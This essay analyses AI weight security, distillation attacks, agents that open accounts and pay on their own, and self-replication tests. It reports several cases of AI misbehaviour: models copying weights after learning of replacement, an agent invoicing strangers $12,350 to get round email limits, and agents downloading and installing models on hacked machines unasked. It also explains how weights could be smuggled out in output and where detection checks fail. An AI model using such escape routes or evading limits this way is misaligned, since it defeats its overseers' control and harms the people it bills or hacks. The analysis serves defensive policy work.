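| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority |

The levels describe human attackers, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists escape by a rogue AI as a separate danger. A model already runs inside the data centre, and if its developer uses it as a software engineer, it may also have a login and permission to change code. The closest human equivalent is an insider, so containing the model seems to require at least SL3, and a higher level if it can hack as well as a state agency.

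Developers' public statements are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers. This comes closest to SL3, and Anthropic promised nothing about foreign intelligence services. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models that could greatly help someone carry out a cyberattack and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company aligns itself only "generally" with RAND, adopting its goals but not its concrete benchmarks. The recommendations also apply to models that reach a given ability, so they don't show which level the company's servers meet today. Google DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4, since one developer's precautions achieve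 less if a similar model leaks from another.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for security against nation states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to plan. Everyday practice can be much looser. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own computers and laptops, though developers would probably end up keeping them only in data centres.

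### Slowing the file down

Model weights are large and take time to copy, which gives defenders some time to respond. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting how much data a server can upload to little more than customers need. It also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take 100 days to upload. An upload limit works the same way whether a person or a model is sending the file.

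But a vendor cannot set the limit below the volume of output it sells. Rinberg and colleagues note that data centres often handle hundreds of gigabytes of customers' data a day. Someone who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, for example by using one word where the model would have chosen another. Each new customer adds traffic that could hide weights, so this protection weakens as the vendor's sales grow.

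Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to catch the altered words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, isolated server that knows the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have produced. Small differences between chips sometimes change the result, so the method estimates how likely each token is given those differences and flags replies that differ too much from the expected output. Checking a finished reply takes less computing time than writing one because the second server can process all its tokens at once.

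In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Delaying a thief may be enough for a developer. If free models catch up within months, as Gertz and Kilcrease predict, a thief who has to wait 200 days gets a model with little commercial value. Delay does not make the stolen model less capable, so it may still be able to hack computers or copy itself. But it adds less danger if people can already download a free model that does the same.

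The method also has a gap that matters more for escape than for theft. It detects software that interferes with the model's choice of words, but it would miss a model that revealed its weights in its normal output, because the second server would produce the same words. A model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, so it would first need some access to the weights file. If the model instead hacked the server and altered the replies, the check would work against it as it does against a person.

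Other protections divide in similar ways.

| Protection | Against a human thief | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Upload limits | Slow the theft | Slow the escape equally |
| Few people with access | Leaves fewer insiders to bribe and passwords to steal | Helps if the developer limits its agents' access too |
| Chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory | Make a copy useless without the key | Work as long as the model cannot get the key |
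| Repeating the model's calculations | Exposes a hacked server | Misses weights in the model's normal output |
| Hidden marks in the weights | Help prove where a stolen file came from | May identify a copy after it has escaped |
| Monitoring what the model does inside the company | Little use | May catch an attempt early |

A developer that worried only about competitors would pay for most of the measures on this list. It would have the least reason to pay for the measure in the last row, which slows its own engineers and guards against something that has not yet caused it to lose a customer.

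Competitors also want more than a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) looks at the methods and know-how behind a model, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation can pass some of them on. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that in October 2026 testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Messages like these could help a rival build a similar model, but a model trying to escape would need its weights to run. Protecting the methods is therefore mostly a commercial matter, except where they would help someone build a dangerous model.

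### Distillation at scale

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability by distillation, without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
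| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in training |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a coding agent might need for seven jobs of 100 steps, so a single account would look ordinary. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

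Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity.

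China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which was released in July. According to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but objects to others distilling them secretly and without permission. Elon Musk, whose company builds competing models, was unsympathetic to Anthropic, writing "How dare they steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers", as quoted in Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*.

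Outsiders can't easily tell how much the accused companies gained. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the benefit probably depends on which ability a company targets, the design of its new model and how well it uses the data.

Anthropic presents distillation mainly as a danger to the public, because a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This argument has some merit. The distillation campaigns sought coding and tool-use abilities, which an agent would also need to copy itself or hack a server. Anthropic can switch off its own service, but nobody can recall a copy's weights once its developer publishes them. However, Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train any competing model, even one with better safeguards than Claude, so concern for the public can explain only part of that ban.

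### What a 90 to 99 percent cut means

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of reasoning distillers harvest from its models by around 90 to 99 percent. Reasoning here means the text a model writes before its answer. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

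Reasoning is especially useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) describes a test in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them real programming problems. A model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent. The model trained on summaries was still good at programming, so a 99 percent cut in stolen reasoning could leave a rival with much more than 1 percent of the benefit. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't notice.

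The new defences work in several ways:

- For some new models, recently created API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning.
- Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A filter blocks tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block.

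Some honest developers have had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages. Others may have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic puts the filter's false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, but an agent may send 100 requests to finish one job. If each request had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly block a request in nearly one job in ten, at the customer's expense. In practice the errors probably cluster around unusual requests, so the booking firm might never see one while a company that studies AI reasoning sees many.

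Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests. At the prices in the earlier metering example, where a million tokens sell for $5 and cost $2 to serve, a vendor would lose $3 million in profit for each trillion tokens it refused. That is a year's profit from about 140 customers who each run the busy agent in that example. If distillation would help a rival take more customers than that, a vendor that cares only about profit should refuse the requests.

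If the distiller can go elsewhere, though, the vendor loses the $3 million and still faces the rival. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledged that distillers are paying customers and that doing nothing is often easier, and it urged other companies to build similar defences.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats distillation as a safety issue. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now also scans what its models send to outside tools, in case an agent passes its reasoning along that way.

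O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise their agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If the booking firm's agent writes that it will delete a database to clear an error message, an engineer who can read this may stop it in time. Hiding the reasoning protects the vendor's asset and may keep hacking skills from spreading, but it gives the firm less warning when an agent goes wrong. The vendor can still read the reasoning, but it has millions of agents to watch and knows little about hotel bookings.

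### Withdrawing a model

Keeping the weights secret also lets the developer change or withdraw a model after people have started using it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a US government order of 12 June required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals. A vendor that doesn't check its users' nationality can obey such an order only by cutting everyone off.

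The government was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers could use the models again through Anthropic's own services from 1 July.

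If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same order could have stopped further downloads but not the copies already running. A stolen copy, or one the model had made of itself, would also have kept working. Withdrawing a model does not affect models distilled from it, so even a developer with perfect weight security can take back only part of what it has released.

Whoever controls a developer can use the power to withdraw its models for good or bad purposes. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for nearly three weeks, though it had done nothing wrong. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the government's talks with Anthropic as ensuring "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover much more than preventing misuse. A government could force a withdrawal to punish a developer that criticised it, or to pressure another country whose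 hospitals and banks depended on the model. A vendor could cut off a customer that had started to compete with it. Open weights protect against all of these abuses because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, even if the model is dangerous.

### Whether better security encourages racing

Some people worry that protecting weights could make AI development more dangerous by giving companies and countries a stronger reason to race. If rivals cannot steal the leading model, the winner keeps its lead for longer, so winning is worth more and losing is worse.

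Suppose a lead is worth *v* a month to whoever holds it and costs the rival *d* a month, and that it lasts *L* months. The difference between winning and losing is then

(*v* + *d*)*L*.

If *v* is $100 million and *d* is $50 million, winning is worth $150 million more than losing when the lead lasts one month, and $1.5 billion more when it lasts ten months. If skipping a safety test raised a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, skipping it would be worth $1.5 million in the first case and $15 million in the second.

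The reasoning resembles the usual argument for copyright, that protection from copying encourages people to invest. It is sound but incomplete, because theft is only one way to lose a lead. A rival may also distil the model, learn the methods behind it or reach the same point independently, and *L* depends on whichever happens first. If theft would take one month, distillation four and the other routes longer, perfect weight security would extend the lead only from one month to four. By the same reasoning, defences against distillation also add to the incentive to race, although people raise the objection mostly about weights.

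A longer lead also gives the developer time it could spend on safety. A developer with a six-month lead can test a model for two months and still be ahead, but one that expects a thief to catch up in weeks loses its lead if it waits. The race also continues after a theft, because the thief can use the stolen model to start developing the next one. Strict security may also slow the leader's own research. Google DeepMind's framework treats harm to innovation as a reason against strict security levels when other developers' weights are less secure.

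Better security could therefore reduce the danger if developers use their lead to test more carefully. The objection is stronger if they use it to sell more and train the next model sooner. Even then, weak security would be a poor way to slow them down, because leaving the weights open to a rival government would also leave them open to criminals and to the model itself.

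## Agents that obtain their own accounts, money and compute

Secret weights keep a model on its developer's servers, but a rented agent that can open an account and pay can still set up its harness and notes on other machines. Its suppliers have different interests in whether it does. If the booking firm's agent rents a second server and runs a copy of itself there, the cloud host gains a customer and the payment firm collects a fee. The model developer also gains while the copy keeps buying its tokens, but loses that business if the copy switches to another model.

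Hosts already compete for agents as customers. On the payments company Stripe's website for its agent service, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, says, "Your customer is increasingly the agent, not just the human behind it." In June 2026 agents were making 70 percent of the requests for API resources that reached Stripe through its command-line tool, according to Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*.

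### How an agent opens an account

On 30 April Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and software, announced a protocol it had designed with Stripe. It lets an agent open a hosting account, buy a web address and put a program online. If the booking firm asked its agent to build and publish a website for a hotel festival, the process would have three steps:

1. **Discovery.** The agent runs a command that lists the services on offer, and chooses hosting and a web address. The list covered 49 providers by June.
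2. **Authorisation.** An engineer at the firm has already signed in to Stripe, which vouches for the engineer's identity. Cloudflare opens an account in the engineer's name and sends back a key for the agent to use. If the engineer already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks for permission to connect the agent to it.
3. **Payment.** Stripe gives Cloudflare a code that lets it bill the engineer's card, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

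A person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* adds a fourth human task, deciding which code changes to accept. It also quotes a viewer who noticed that the user in Cloudflare's demonstration asked for superseal.club but the agent bought superseal.cc. At the time, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered nothing similar and still required a person to open a cloud account.

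The $100 monthly cap applies to each provider separately, so an agent that used all 49 providers could spend $4,900 a month unless the customer had also set an overall limit. Customers change these limits with a command in the same tool that the agent uses, as Stripe's *projects billing* page shows, so anyone relying on the cap should probably block the agent from running that command. Even $100 is enough for a good deal of copying, because it would pay for at least ten small servers at $5 to $10 a month each, and each server could run a harness that calls a model hosted elsewhere.

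Stripe's (2026) terms for the service make the customer responsible for everything the agent buys, including purchases it makes without authority or because of a hallucination. The customer is also "solely responsible for terminating" the agent's authority.

### Accounts that start without a person

In June Cloudflare began letting agents put programs online without even a sign-in. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque give a commercial reason in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*: an agent that gets stuck at a sign-up page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". When an agent without an account tries to put a program online, Cloudflare's software gives it instructions for getting a temporary account. The program runs for 60 minutes. If a person signs in and claims the account within that time, it becomes permanent. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes it.

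In April, a person had to accept the terms of service. With a temporary account, running the command counts as agreeing to them, so an agent can accept them with nobody watching.

Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists several limits. The agent's computer must solve a puzzle before the agent can have an account, which in Cloudflare's example takes 16 million calculations done one after another. This takes seconds for one account but would slow down someone who wants thousands. Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can open accounts and may refuse suspicious requests. Each account can hold a 100-megabyte database and about five gigabytes of other files. That is enough space for the booking firm's agent to store its scripts and notes, but not for a leading open-weight model of about one terabyte.

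An agent can ask for a new account when the old one expires. Until it reached Cloudflare's rate limit, it could in principle move its files to a new account every hour without involving a person. Cloudflare has a commercial reason for that limit because these accounts are free, and it would have less reason to limit an agent that paid.

### Payments by software

An agent without a card can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with its secret key can use. The most common scheme for this is x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare started and the Linux Foundation now looks after, according to Visa. It is named after the web error code "402 Payment Required", which was hardly used before. The agent requests a page or a piece of data, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third company, called a facilitator,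 checks the signature and transfers the money, and the server sends the page or data. The wallet serves as the identity, according to KPMG, so nobody has to log in or prove who they are.

Most x402 payments probably don't come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, totaling $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each on average. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents.

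The range is wide because an agent and an ordinary script leave the same record. Hodge took varied payments as a sign of an agent and repeated payments of the same price as a sign of a script, which would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing. But other counts shrink similarly. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, cuts a reported $24 million in 30 days to $1.6 million.

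### Agents that try to support themselves

An agent that can open accounts and make payments still needs money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the point at which an agent can fund itself. Over a day or a week, its expected income has to satisfy

*R* ≥ *C*<sub>model</sub> + *C*<sub>tools</sub> + *C*<sub>servers</sub> + *C*<sub>fees</sub> + *C*<sub>retries</sub>,

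where the last two terms are the fees on its payments and the cost of failed attempts. An agent that completes a job may still lose money if it uses too many tokens on the way.

So far the agents in published trials have fallen far short of supporting themselves. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents each received $600 and had to earn more before it ran out. They ran on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The researchers deleted that clause in late April. None of the agents earned enough to continue, and from 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named Sami. The researchers call this the first income that an agent earned outside a task they had set. According to Sami's blog, samiopenlife, the agent earned $50 over 79 days and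 spent $2,370.

The paper, which covers the first twelve weeks, describes people opening accounts for the agents, repairing failures and paying the allowance. By contrast, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reported that the researchers walked away, five agents died and Sami survived by freelancing.

Bottleneck Labs ran a shorter trial with stronger models, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. The models earned nothing from customers and used about $2,800 worth of model time. In an earlier 24-hour trial, one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a working phone app and also brought in no new revenue.

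Promoters are more optimistic about such agents. Sigil Wen built Automaton, an open-source agent, to pay for its own computer and copy itself. Its description says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) relays the claim that thousands of these agents are running and that they use up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This spending does not show that any of them earns enough to cover its costs. *The Graveyard*, from a similar platform called build or die, lists 66 agents that have stopped, most of them because their deposit ran out.

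Some agents beg for money by email. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. One agent wrote that it had gone 26 days without an order and was trying to earn its first $20.

Agents don't yet appear able to support themselves by selling services to other agents, and their trading record is also poor. On 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued 30 days of use of 97,660 services at $87,487, or about 90 cents per service. That figure uses list prices, which buyers may not have paid. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that most cryptocurrency "investment agents" did not trade on their own, and that the median return was negative on every platform it studied.

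This could change quickly, because models have improved since the summer and, as Qu and colleagues point out, an agent needs only one profitable niche. They cite an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, though that figure comes from the agent's developer. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failures partly to sign-up forms, phone checks and CAPTCHAs, which keep agents out of most paid work.

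### Checks that depend on not getting paid

Companies put up many of those barriers to avoid losing money. Suppose a host rents out a server for $50 a month, bills at the end of the month and spends $30 to run it. Each customer who doesn't pay costs the host $30. If one new customer in ten doesn't pay, the host should spend up to $3 per new customer on a check that would keep the non-payers out. If customers pay in advance and can't reverse the payment, the check saves the host no money.

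An agent can cause this kind of loss without any fraud. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to scan a hobbyists' network in May 2026 and rented five large Amazon servers, running up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. Amazon reduced the bill to $1,894, and the agent's owner asked the community for donations. Amazon has some reason to prevent bills that its customers can't pay, but that doesn't give it a reason to stop a rich customer's agent from renting the same five servers all year.

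| Check | Loss it prevents | If the agent pays on time |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | Unpaid bills | The host has a reason to raise it |
| Card fraud screening | Chargebacks, where a bank takes a disputed payment back from the seller | It finds nothing if the card is genuine, and x402 payments don't use cards |
| Phone or identity check | Fraud, and fines where the law requires the check | It still stops an agent that has no person's identity to use |
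| Limits on free accounts | Free use of machines | The agent no longer needs a free account |
| Abuse monitoring | Complaints and harm to other customers | It still stops spam and attacks |

Identity checks are the most reliable safeguard, but a person may have to pass them only once. After the engineer signs in to Stripe, the agent can open accounts with dozens of companies in the engineer's name. Fraud monitoring also works less well on agents. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to trigger most alarms based on value, but frequent enough to trigger most alarms based on the number of payments.

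Companies monitor for abuse even when an agent pays, but each company watches only its own service. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, email providers cut off an agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 after it sent too many messages. The agent then used Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and in its reasoning it described the invoices as a delivery method "not subject to my email limits". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices after people complained.

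### A solvent agent that nobody supervises

Suppose the booking firm sets up an agent to sell hotel price data to other agents at 10 cents a query. The agent answers 3,000 queries a month and takes in $300. It pays $150 for tokens and $50 for a server, and saves the remaining $100. It breaks no rules. Then the firm closes and everyone forgets about the agent.

If the agent pays with the firm's card, it will stop soon after the bank closes the firm's account. The card thus provides an unintended check that the firm still exists, which a cryptocurrency wallet does not. Qu and colleagues name services that already accept cryptocurrency for model use. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that paid for its own rented servers in Bitcoin, though it was not built on a language model.

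The agent is still easy to switch off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet lets an agent pay without approval but doesn't stop an administrator from shutting down its server. The agent's money can also be frozen, because 99.6 percent of x402 payments by value use USDC, a digital dollar whose issuer can freeze a wallet's balance. But shutting the agent down would cost the host $50 a month and the developer $150, and wouldn't save either of them from another loss. Stripe's terms leave it to the customer to shut the agent down, but that customer no longer exists.

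Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents survives if it starts new copies faster than companies can take them down. If nobody is trying to remove it, an agent could last for years by replacing its server whenever one fails.

None of the trials produced an agent like this, and one that only sold hotel prices might do no harm. But one of the OpenLife agents accepted a key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. If the forgotten agent did the same with an attacker's email, the attacker could take over its accounts and savings without anyone noticing. The agent might also change its behaviour if sales fell. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to keep earning may drift into spam or fraud if these pay better. The host might then detect this through its abuse monitoring, but only after the agent had started to harm people.

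One possible remedy is based on Cloudflare's temporary accounts, which disappear unless a person claims them. Cloudflare requires this only once, but a host could require it every year. If a host had 10,000 paying accounts that each brought in $20 of profit a month, and 3 percent of their owners missed the reminder, it would lose $6,000 of profit a month, mostly from customers who had done nothing wrong. A competitor without the rule could win those customers.

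## Open weights and open agent frameworks

The forgotten agent that sold hotel prices ran on a rented model, so the model's developer could have stopped it by cancelling its access key. If the booking firm had built the agent from an open-weight model and an open-source harness, only the owner of the machine it ran on could have switched it off. The developer would also have had no sales to protect, because it gave up control over copies when it published the weights. Developers usually publish weights for commercial reasons too.

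### Why firms publish weights

A developer that publishes a model lets its competitors host it and charge for access. The developer can still come out ahead if the model becomes much more popular as a result. Suppose total use grows by a factor of *g*, the developer keeps a share *s* of the hosting, and competition between hosts cuts the profit on a million tokens from *m* to *m*′. On hosting alone, publishing pays when

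*g* × *s* × *m*′ > *m*.

If the profit falls from $2 to 50 cents and the developer keeps a quarter of the hosting, use has to grow more than sixteenfold for the developer to earn more by publishing. A little-known developer can hope for that much growth but a market leader can't, which helps explain why challengers publish their models while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones closed. It also suggests that a challenger will publish less as it gains customers.

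Other firms earn money from products or services that free models make more useful. Nvidia publishes its own models and sells chips, which every copy of a model needs to run. Cloud companies charge for the computing that those copies use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because selling access to models was not its business. Free models also limit what rivals can charge, which most hurts those that sell only models.

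Free copies can also serve as advertising. Engineers build tools for a model they can download, and a licence can require large users to display the model's name, as Kimi K2's does.

Moonshot publishes its weights and sells hosting. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it was the only seller for less than two weeks. Moonshot kept some advantages after that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes. Running a model of that size requires a set of expensive chips, so a twelve-person firm would still pay someone to host it.

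### What developers hold back

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. It had also kept earlier Max models closed, so this was more a way of dividing its range than a retreat from open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February, included smaller models with instructions for running them locally. Alibaba gives away the small models, which attract developers, and earns revenue from the large one. This keeps the model that could do the most harm closed, but leaves the ones that would be easiest to copy onto other people's machines freely available.

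Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its best model's training before publishing the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Removing the material is probably harder to undo than a trained refusal, because anyone restoring the knowledge has to find suitable data and train the model on it. At 81 percent, though, most of the ability remains.

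Moonshot's incentive to curb its new Kimi model's hacking ability is not obvious. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the change with growing fears of AI-powered attacks, and a developer that hopes to sell abroad has reason to avoid being blamed for one. Weaker hacking skills would hinder an agent that has to break into a machine before copying itself there, but not one that uses its owner's payment card to rent the machine.

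### OpenClaw on the user's own machine

Model weights need other software to act as an agent, and OpenClaw, the harness at the centre of the subscription disputes, provides it for free. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it after Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude. By early February 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure how many people use the software. Nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents are running, because no vendor has to bill for them.

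A user installs OpenClaw on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine and sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The harness stores the agent's instructions and memory as text files on that machine and can wake the agent at regular intervals to look for work. The user chooses the model, which may be a hosted one such as Claude or an open-weight one running on the same computer.

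This arrangement removes most of the lock-in that a vendor could build around an agent's memory. If the booking firm ran its agent on OpenClaw, an engineer or the agent itself could move the agent to another machine by copying a folder.

OpenClaw's one restriction on copying is a standard instruction not to pursue replication, which anyone can delete, as the OpenLife researchers did. Steinberger doesn't charge for copies, so he loses nothing when an agent makes one, and he couldn't find the copies even if he wanted to.

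### What tests of self-replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the longest record of self-replication test results. Models' success rate on the institute's tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests cover the separate skills that copying requires, and the institute stresses that models showed these skills only in controlled, simplified environments. It found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

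Whether an attempt counts as spontaneous depends partly on the test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the Palisade Research study, cites a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers designed both situations to tempt the models, but an agent at work may also come under pressure that nobody designed.

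In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman asked whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap household devices. Their results were mixed:

| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A model with 9 billion parameters | Got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware |
| Gemma 4, with 26 billion | Ran across 15 television boxes, very slowly |
| Models with up to 30 billion | Managed many single steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them |
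| GLM-5.2, a larger model | Completed the whole sequence in 4 of 5 trials of a simplified test |

Small models were also better at setting up on a new device when earlier copies had left them notes. Their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models might be able to replicate soon after.

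The television boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set, and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A 500-token reply takes 21 minutes at that speed. A day's output is about 34,000 tokens, worth 17 cents at the metering example's price of $5 per million tokens. A copied model spread across devices like these hardly threatens any vendor's sales, so a vendor has little commercial reason to hunt for it.

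An unchecked worm that doubled every three days would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a real botnet of that size, Kimwolf. Its devices together would have about the computing power of 40 high-end data-centre chips. Defenders could also notice the spread, because household devices don't normally send each other large files, and internet providers could cut off the infected ones.

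Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the study as "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target devices without passwords. These are fair objections to any claim that such a worm exists, but Zhou and Freeman don't make that claim. As quoted in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objections also don't affect the finding that a useful model can run on very cheap hardware.

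Saxton's own experiment suggests that the smallest models are still far from reliable. When he ran a one-billion-parameter model on his home computer and let it control three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

Larger models are more capable but harder to move. Security experts told Live Science that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious. A worm therefore has to balance capability against size, which gets easier as small models improve.

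### Closed models that copied an open one

Palisade tested whether AI models could set up a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 33 percent, and Qwen3.5-122B itself 19 percent.

Claude and GPT could not copy their own weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those on their servers. Palisade gave them Qwen's weights instead, and they installed Qwen on the machines they broke into. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen from a public site without being told it could. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

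Anthropic's secrecy protected Claude's weights, which never left the company's servers, and Anthropic could have charged for every token the agent used to install Qwen. But the agent still installed a working AI system on a machine it had hacked. Under the definitions used here, this is one program installing another rather than self-copying, though the difference would matter little to the machine's owner.

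The argument from profit holds only if whatever prevents unpaid copies also prevents dangerous ones. Keeping weights secret does both only as long as no open model is good enough to do the damage. Secrecy still limits which models can spread. Qwen was much worse than Opus at making further copies, so the first Qwen copy was less dangerous than the Opus agent that made it, but that gap narrows with each open release.

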